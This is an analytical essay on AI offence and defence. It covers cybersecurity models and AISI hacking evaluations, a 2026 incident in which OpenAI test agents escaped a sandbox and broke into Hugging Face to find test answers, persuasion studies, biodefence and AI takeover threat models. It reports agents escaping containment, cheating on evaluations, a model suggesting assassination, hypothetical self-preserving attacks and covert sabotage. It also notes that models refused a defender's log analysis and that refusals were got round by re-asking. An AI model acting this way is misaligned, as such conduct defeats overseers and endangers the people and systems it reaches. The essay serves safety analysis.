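Companies do sometimes accept a larger penalty alone. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, although both decisions followed visible failures by its own models. Anthropic is well known for safety work, and its Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026. This is good evidence that a developer can spend heavily on safety and still compete. It doesn't show that the penalty is zero, since Anthropic might have been further ahead without that spending, and its policy no longer requires it to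 accept whatever penalty safety imposes.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some alignment work earns back its cost within months, which some people call an alignment windfall. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that more safety always means a lower score. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI would have struggled to sell that model to businesses, so training it to behave better made commercial sense.

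Other safety work may offset its own penalty in similar ways. An AI research assistant that works in small, visible steps is easier to supervise and more useful to a scientist who has to check its answers. Tools for examining a model's internal workings can help a company find ordinary faults as well as dangerous ones. A reputation for safety can also help a company hire researchers.

Attackers can often use alignment techniques that also make AI more capable, so the main benefit of these techniques is that they make more of the world's AI aligned. Even companies that care only about profit have a reason to adopt them.

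However, companies have much less reason to fix problems that their customers don't notice. An AI that gathers money and influence for its owner may be more profitable in the short term than one that doesn't. A model that behaves badly only in rare situations may sell just as well until one arises. Governments can change this by requiring tests for such failures or making companies pay for the damage, so that careless developers bear the cost too.

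## Can AI defenders keep pace with AI attackers in computer security?

How much capability a defending AI can give up for safety depends on how hard it is to defend. Computer security offers the most evidence, because attackers and defenders there already use AI. It also bears directly on takeover, since a hostile AI would have to get past other people's security to copy itself or steal money.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

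A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets somebody do something the owner didn't intend, such as reading private files. An exploit takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers don't know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it.

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws with much the same tools. A defender who finds one can remove it for every user, but only after someone writes a patch and the users install it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to see where the flaw was. Users who install the patch late may therefore be in more danger than they were before its release.

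### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a piece of software has *N* flaws and each side finds a random selection of them. If the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* flaws and the defender enough to find *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

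min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of flaws an attacker can exploit is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, but eventually the defender finds so many of the flaws that further effort leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because an invader can go through the gap.

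The model assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. To see what happens otherwise, suppose there are *V* flaws, of which the attacker finds a share *a* and the defender a share *d*. If a share *r* of the defender's finds are fixed in time, the number the attacker can still use is

*V* × *a* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

The table shows the result for 100 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them:

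| Share each side finds | Usable flaws if all finds are fixed | If 80% are fixed | If 50% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the number the attacker can use rises until each side finds a share 1/(2r) of them, where r is the share of the flaws it finds that the defender fixes. After that, the number falls. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the peak comes when each side finds half the flaws. If it fixes 80%, the peak comes at 62.5%. If it fixes half or less, the number never falls, so AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws only helps the attacker. Slow repair therefore limits how much a defender can gain from better AI.

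The share of flaws a defender fixes also affects how much an alignment tax matters. Suppose the attacker finds 99% of the flaws but the defender's safer, weaker AI finds only 90%. The number of usable flaws rises from 1 to about 10 if the defender fixes everything it finds, and from 21 to 28 if it fixes 80%. A weaker AI is therefore a serious handicap for a defender who fixes nearly everything it finds, but a fairly small one for a defender who already knows of more flaws than it can fix.

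Even the best result in the table leaves the defender at risk. If an average of one usable flaw remains, there is about a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one, and one may be enough to get in.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. But they point out that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI and find the same 50 flaws. If the defender patches all 50 before the attacker can use them, the attacker has none left, compared with 25 if their finds were independent.

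Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, but developers add them all the time. The number of unfixed flaws at any moment depends partly on how long each one lasts. If a program gains ten flaws a month and each takes three months to find and fix, about 30 are unfixed on average. If each takes a week, the average is only two or three. AI could lower that number by helping to check new code, or raise it by letting people write far more code.

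The prediction that defence eventually wins depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that large technology companies will probably invest in defence, and some have begun to invest in AI for it, but many other organisations lag behind. If attackers improve with AI and a hospital doesn't use it to strengthen its defences, the hospital becomes more vulnerable.

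*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason why the balance might even move the other way. In its model, the attacker's AI can make the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to avoid detection. The more a defender relies on AI, the more an attacker gains by undermining it, so a defender could start with an advantage and lose some of it as it invests more in AI. This problem seems more relevant to AI that watches for intruders than to AI that finds flaws to patch, because an attacker can't evade a patch that works.

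### What AI attackers can do

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on hacking tasks in closed environments. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic announced that month, succeeded on 73% of expert tasks. No model had been able to complete tasks at that level before April 2025, and two years before the evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner's tasks. The Decoder reported that in a later AISI comparison, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

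These tasks test separate skills, while a real attack requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment.

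By May, a newer version of the same model could finish both. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It can no longer tell from its tests, because both models succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks, and only six of those take an expert eight hours or more.

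AISI's limits on how much text a model may produce can make its tests understate what attackers can do. AISI limits text on each of the shorter tasks to keep results comparable, but the strongest models do better with a higher limit. They were still improving at the much higher limit it allows on the ranges. However, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not show the skill a task was meant to measure.

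The most important limitation is that nobody was defending the ranges. The attacker started with access to the network and was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is bad news for organisations with poor security, but much weaker evidence about whether AI defenders can keep up with AI attackers.

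### How fast does a defender have to be?

Most figures on the speed of real attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. One such company, CrowdStrike, measures how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer it enters to another on the same network. It reports that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. In the earlier example of an intrusion response, an AI adviser that waited for human approval at each of eight steps took 88 minutes, and one that waited only twice took 28 minutes. Only the second would be faster than the average criminal intruder in 2025, and only by a minute.

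Attackers have also become quicker to use newly discovered flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to five days in 2023. Another company, VulnCheck, looked at flaws that attackers are known to have started using in the first half of 2025. Nearly a third were attacked on or before the day they became public, too early for prompt patching to prevent those attacks.

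Security companies have a commercial interest in making attacks look fast, and they count only the attacks they know about. Much of the acceleration came before AI could do much hacking, so AI can't explain all of it. But faster attacks are still a worrying trend for defenders who rely on people to approve each step.

Relative speed matters so much because an intruder usually has to get through several layers of defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this as a race between the attacker getting past each layer and the defender detecting it. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of five layers undetected, the chance of getting through all five is about 3%. If faster AI raises the chance at each layer to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%. That is as bad for the defender as facing five times as many attacks, and the defender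 would need ten layers instead of five to bring the chance back down to 3%.

Defenders can slow attackers down as well as speed themselves up. For example, they can require approval for risky actions, limit how fast anyone can copy data, or lock accounts after suspicious behaviour. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. An AI that could hack very quickly might therefore benefit less from its speed than one would expect.

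Defenders have to divide their budget between finding flaws and removing intruders. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the best division when a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how hard to try. If attacking is very cheap, the defender should put all its additional money into responding faster to intrusions. As attacking gets more expensive, the defender should spend on finding flaws too. In one case, a defender that invested in both could deter the attacker for 24% less than one that could only invest in finding flaws. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning is plausible, because removing intruders quickly helps even when a defender can't keep them out.

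AI seems to make attacks cheap. AISI found that a long attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The model completed only half the steps on average, but an expert's time would cost far more.

### Are defenders fixing the flaws that AI finds?

The clearest test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted flaws, without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 (about 80%). They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and patched 11 (61%).

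These results are impressive, but a patch that passes the organisers' tests isn't yet a repair in the sense of the model. The people who maintain a program have to check a patch and release it, and then users have to install it. Suppose somebody confirms 90% of an AI's finds in time, developers release patches for 80% of those, and 70% of users install them. Then *r* is only about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50%, which is the level at which better flaw-finding stops ever helping the defender. (This treats a flaw that 70% of users have patched as 70% fixed.)

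Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in other people's software, shows how well defence can work when flaws are found and fixed quickly. In July 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a database program used in billions of devices, that only attackers had known about and were about to use. The developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Outsiders can't easily check how close the attack was, and we can't judge from one success how many similar flaws Big Sleep missed. The following month, Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities. Human experts reviewed each one before Google reported it to the developers, which prevents false alarms but still limits how fast the programme can go.

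The gap between finding and fixing flaws is much wider in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. When Anthropic announced the project in April 2026, it said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws and over 99% of them were still unpatched. That is partly because Anthropic had found many of them only recently, and developers normally get some months to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Some developers have been very quick. Mozilla said that a single version of Firefox, released the same month, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

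Mozilla has a large team of professional engineers and can update most of its users' browsers automatically. A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings can't deal with 271 reports in a month, and the owner of an old industrial controller may have to stop a factory to install a patch. So the same AI can raise *r* in the model for one kind of software and barely change it for another.

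OpenAI's Daybreak may be especially useful for confirming that flaws are real, because false reports waste maintainers' limited time. But neither programme can make a third party install a patch.

AI can also look for mistakes in how people have set up their systems, which they can often correct without waiting for a developer. AISI used frontier models this way in July to test its own research platform. The British government has also begun trying such models in its own defences. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives a good reason to do so: tests in synthetic environments reveal only a limited amount about real ones.

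### How long is the head start?

Glasswing and Daybreak help most while defenders have better models than attackers. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a reasonable guide to how soon an ordinary criminal could get the same abilities. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag was about four months for AI in general.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. The best open-weight model AISI had tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between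 January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones. That helps defenders find flaws, but better AI doesn't necessarily shorten the time it takes to install patches. Suppose a defender needs a month to find a flaw and developers need another to release a patch. A four-month head start then leaves two months for everyone to install it. Any organisation that takes three will be exposed for a month to attackers who can find the flaw themselves.

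The lag could be longer for the most recent models. If it were four to seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, counting from its announcement. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

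Some attackers, such as a state with its own frontier model or a stolen one, may not lag behind defenders. Most defenders outside the vetted programmes can't use the head start.

Once an open-weight model has caught up, there is little to stop criminals from using it. GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, complied with almost all of AISI's requests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI got round this by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with exploit writing and attacks without objecting. These models can also be very cheap. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6.

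Low prices also help defenders, who can search their own code for a few dollars. A company can also run an open-weight model privately on data it doesn't want to send to anyone else, which can matter a lot, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could write exploits, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to look for them.

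The attack began on Thursday 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents got into Hugging Face's main systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access about two and a half days later, on Monday 13 July. In total they carried out about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A person would have found it tedious to try so many things, but an AI can quickly replace each failed approach with another.

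Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to pick out real signs of trouble from the daily noise in its security data. Several of these signs together revealed the break-in. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two companies made contact. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI noticed something wrong on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the agents had been locked out for almost a week.

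An AI defender did catch an AI attacker, but it took two and a half days, far longer than the 29 minutes an average criminal needs to start spreading through a network. The agents reached several of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that much of the delay came from getting somebody to act during a weekend, which a more capable monitoring model wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

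The damage was limited partly because the agents weren't trying to cause any. They obtained some internal datasets and login details, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an employee who noticed that whenever the agents gave the company's cloud systems a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An attacker trying to do damage would have had the same two and a half days to do it.

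Once the agents were out, Hugging Face had to work out what they had done. It first gave the records to leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the job, as Forlini reported. Their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It ran the model on its own computers, so none of the stolen passwords in the records left the company.

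The refusals slowed the defender without restraining the attacker. They seem to have hindered the investigation more than the initial detection, since Hugging Face says the problem arose when it began to analyse the records. The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack, but it didn't conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

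Hugging Face also managed with a weaker AI than its attacker had. By AISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best released models, while OpenAI says one of the attacking agents was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month. Reading a complete record of an attack is easier than carrying one out, and the defender could also shut down machines and cancel passwords, which the attacker couldn't prevent. A defender's AI could therefore probably still investigate and contain an attack even if making it safe weakened it quite a lot. The case doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could have kept the agents out.

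Few organisations could have responded as well. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had suitable hardware and staff who knew how to switch models during an emergency. A hospital or a small town's water utility would probably have had to find outside help first, and the intruder could have kept working in the meantime.

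## Can defence keep pace in biology, persuasion and the physical world?

Patching software doesn't protect people from a new disease, a persuasive lie or a swarm of drones. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin makes the fullest case that people could survive such attacks. In the scenario he criticises, the leading AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in mid-2030, although medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a world that capable would also be far better protected against infection, provided the leading AI isn't the only powerful one.

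### Making an attack uncertain

Buterin hopes that uncertainty about success would deter an AI from attacking, but this depends on what the AI already has and what it could win. Suppose the AI values total control at 1, its present position at *v*, and a failed attack at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is greater than *v*. An AI that already runs much of the economy might have *v* = 0.8, so it would need better than an 80% chance. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next week has a *v* close to zero, so it would gain from attacking even with a very small chance of success. Deterrence might work on the powerful AI in the scenario, but not on a weak one with little to lose.

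Buterin would rather protect likely targets, for example with air filters, than hunt attackers, because catching every attacker would require a single dominant power that watches everyone. Rivals would see that power as a threat. A hostile AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it against people, while air filters would be much less useful to an attacker.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that protecting targets is better where possible. However, he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the most powerful AIs have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not need to be.

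Buterin says his defences depend on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
2. The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
3. The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first depends on choices governments make in the next few years, such as whether they all rely on one contractor. On the second, he expects developers will eventually find almost every flaw in critical software before releasing it, though slow patching suggests this is a long way off.

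### Stopping an airborne disease

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer than one. Buterin suggests three ways to lower that number. Cleaning indoor air with ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut transmission 4-fold. Tests that let people find out within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, could cut it 3-fold. Strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs could cut it another 1.5-fold. Together, these measures could cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5).

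Buterin says a 10- to 20-fold reduction in transmission would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, but the lower end of that range isn't enough for measles. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.67 and 1, which is just enough to stop the disease. A 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread, but more slowly.

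The calculation also assumes that the measures work everywhere. If a measure cuts transmission *k*-fold but covers only a share *c* of it, the fraction that remains is

1 − *c*(1 − 1/*k*)

The table applies this to Buterin's three estimates, assuming that the gaps in one measure are unrelated to the gaps in the others:

| Share of transmission covered | Cleaner air | Fast testing | Stronger immunity | Combined |
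|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 90% | 3.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 80% | 2.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.3-fold |
| 50% | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 2.9-fold |

Coverage of 80% would stop any disease that infects up to seven people per case, including the original strain of COVID-19, though even 90% would not stop measles in a population without immunity. Defences well short of Buterin's could therefore prevent many attacks, but an attacker would presumably look for one they don't prevent.

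Deployment is a long way behind. In 2023, the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak, but it is voluntary unless a government adopts it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention monitors wastewater in much of the country, mostly for diseases it already knows about. Buterin wants systems that would also detect new ones. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this, because they detect only genetic sequences chosen in advance. Projects that sequence everything in a sample can detect new diseases, but they cover far fewer places.

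Vaccines now take much less time to develop than they used to. Regulators authorised the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. But in August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that developers can redesign fastest. Even 100 days is slow compared with an epidemic. Cases that double every three days grow a billionfold in 90 days if nothing slows them, so clean air and early detection have to hold the disease back until a vaccine is ready.

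Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, though they describe their comparison of domains as speculative. Buterin acknowledges that many of his proposed defences would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but he argues that AI would make them much easier to deploy by the time it could carry out a biological attack.

### How persuasive is AI?

None of this helps if a hostile AI can persuade people that they don't need defences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

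In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI trying to raise that rating, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it:

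| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. But none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

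The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing when a partner said something false.

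In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. This matters because changing what people do is harder than changing their survey answers.

However, the effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake. Moving someone 13 points on housing or tax policy is much easier than persuading an engineer to hand over a password or a government to abandon its defences.

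A hostile AI could compensate by talking to people repeatedly, or to millions at once. It wouldn't need to be a frontier model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which researchers trained very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. Restricting access to the strongest models would therefore do little to limit persuasion.

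Limiting the speed and length of messages might do more, because those limits removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. A messaging service could impose them on suspected AI accounts. But it would have to identify those accounts first, and a slower AI could still hold a very large number of conversations.

### Can people resist with help?

Buterin wants people to have a personal AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and warns them about manipulation. It could be slightly weaker than the AI trying to persuade them. As an early example, he cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on a person's phone for scams and rumours.

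A simple warning can make AI much less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short notice explaining that companies or other users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their attitudes by about 48%. Telling them which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally, which is encouraging, because people who distrust all AI would also ignore one that was trying to protect them. The study hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

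Warnings during a conversation might help even more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half of them saw labels that flagged manipulative messages and explained the tactic and the aim behind it. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

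But the labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which a real defender wouldn't see. When Smith and colleagues asked another AI to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% is therefore closer to what a perfect detector could achieve than to what anyone can build now.

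In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Buterin's idea: a separate AI that watched the conversation and warned the user when it detected manipulation. They divided 150 people among a control group and four versions of the tool. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings during the conversation lowered that to 53.7%, but the other three versions, which briefed people beforehand or made them write a response, had no statistically significant effect. The simple warnings worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants did not report any of the manipulative messages.

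A weaker AI can help people resist a stronger one, but even in the best realistic result, people still followed more than half of the bad advice. The manipulative AIs in these tests also weren't trained to defeat the warnings. A hostile AI could tell users that their defensive AI is broken or biased, or learn which phrases don't trigger its warnings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in the discussion of Buterin's essay, that defences like these don't get built in time. If defensive AI naturally keeps up, he asks, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions chatbots have encouraged, and why didn't somebody build it beforehand? Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the people who make the most important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers. Institutions can also require several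 people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three officials, it would persuade all three only once in a thousand attempts, though an argument that works on one may well work on the others.

### What would a defender have to build?

A physical defence has to cover many targets. Barten and Martin suggest protecting power grids, data centres and transport hubs with better monitoring, counter-drone systems, stronger structures and rapid response teams. Water, food supplies and medicine factories would presumably need protection too. So would existing weapons, since an AI that could seize or trigger them wouldn't have to build its own. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who commented on their post, considers nuclear weapons the biggest risk.

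Defences take time to build, even with good plans. In 2024, advisers to the US government reported that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for large electrical transformers, so a grid that loses many of them at once could take years to repair unless it has spares. Fitting air-cleaning equipment in buildings is simpler but involves far more sites. If a country has six million shops, schools and workplaces, and 10,000 crews each equip one building per working day, the job takes almost two and a half years, not counting homes.

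If an attacking AI needs its own factories and robots, slow construction delays it too, which gives the defender time to notice and respond. This is the strongest part of Buterin's argument, because it would be strange if only one side could build quickly. But slow construction favours an AI that attacks with existing weapons or breaks existing infrastructure, because it can act immediately while the defender still has to build.

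Commenters on Buterin's essay disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, partly because the superintelligence might think of a strategy they had missed. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could progress, replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable because large physical projects take years. His answer is convincing for attacks that require a lot of construction, but much less so for hacking or persuasion.

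Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects alignment taxes to set careful companies back by more than that. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a performance tax of about 50% to 78% would cause a three-month delay. If AI progress had sped up by then, as it does in the scenario, it would take a larger tax to cause the same delay.

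Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks Buterin's picture needs far more independent AIs than the scenario has, since all the best AIs there belong to one coalition. Even hundreds of AI companies might not help, he thinks, because they would train their models in similar ways on similar data. People in the scenario also depend on the coalition's AIs to design their defences, and the AIs could quietly do the job badly. Davidson suggested having human experts list the most promising defences separately, so that a good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would agree on what a missing idea meant.

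### Is losing in one area enough?

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers, hoping each one stops what the others miss. Barten and Martin illustrate this with a hypothetical logistics AI that passes its alignment tests but has a hidden goal of gaining more control over its network. Security software detects strange traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the system before it can do much harm.

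Layers of defence help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. It doesn't have to if victory in a single area is enough for takeover, which Barten and Martin call the "single domain theorem". If defences in biology, computer security, persuasion and physical security each have an independent 90% chance of holding, the attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of winning in all four areas, but about a 34% chance of winning in at least one.

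The theorem is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about whether any single area is enough for a takeover. Buterin thinks a disease alone probably wouldn't kill everyone, because some people would have good enough protection. But an attacker might be able to take over by killing a small part of the population and threatening to continue. Attacks in one area could also weaken defences in another. Hacking could disable disease monitoring, and persuasion could stop a government from paying for it. Defences that work without a network connection or anyone's continued attention, such as a basic air filter, are valuable partly because they are harder to defeat this way.

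Seth Herd accepts that defences like Buterin's would help against human-level AI, but thinks they would do little against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. He calls them a stopgap that would provide months to years of improved safety, which he thinks could still be crucial. His objection is strongest against defences designed for particular attacks, since nobody can design one for a weapon they haven't imagined. General defences should last longer because they don't depend on predicting the attack. An air filter, for example, can remove a pathogen that nobody has identified, though it won't stop an attack that doesn't travel through the air. Buterin would answer that defenders need a near-equal AI to invent new countermeasures, and he agrees that defence is unrealistic without one.

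### More than one balance

Asking whether attack or defence has the advantage overall may also be a mistake. An essay from the blog The Course Correct argues that the offence–defence balance depends on who is fighting, where, and what they want, so there is no single balance. It expresses each balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, so a higher number favours defence.

In its example, attacking country B costs country A three times as much as defending costs B, a ratio of 3:1. If B attacks A, the ratio is 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which means that both countries have reason to prefer attacking to defending, even though A would be at a disadvantage as the attacker. A then builds strong border walls, which change the second ratio to 1:1 and the combined ratio to 3:1, so both countries now have reason to prefer defence.

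The walls create a different problem with country C, which has biological weapons. C had never used them against A because the disease might spread back to its own people. The walls make that less likely, so the balance between A and C might shift to 1:50 in favour of attack. Averaging 3:1 and 1:50 (by taking the square root of their product) gives about 1:4, which favours attack. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how best to combine balances, but any sensible method would have to include the new danger.

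The Course Correct concludes that defensive technology needs diplomacy and careful planning alongside it. Its example uses invented countries, so it shows that a defence can backfire, but not how often. Vaccines and clean air could conceivably backfire as the walls did, by making a state less afraid that its own biological weapons would rebound on it. A hostile AI can't catch a disease, so it wouldn't have that reason to hold back unless it still depended on human workers.

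## Could an AI remove a hostile AI that has already spread?

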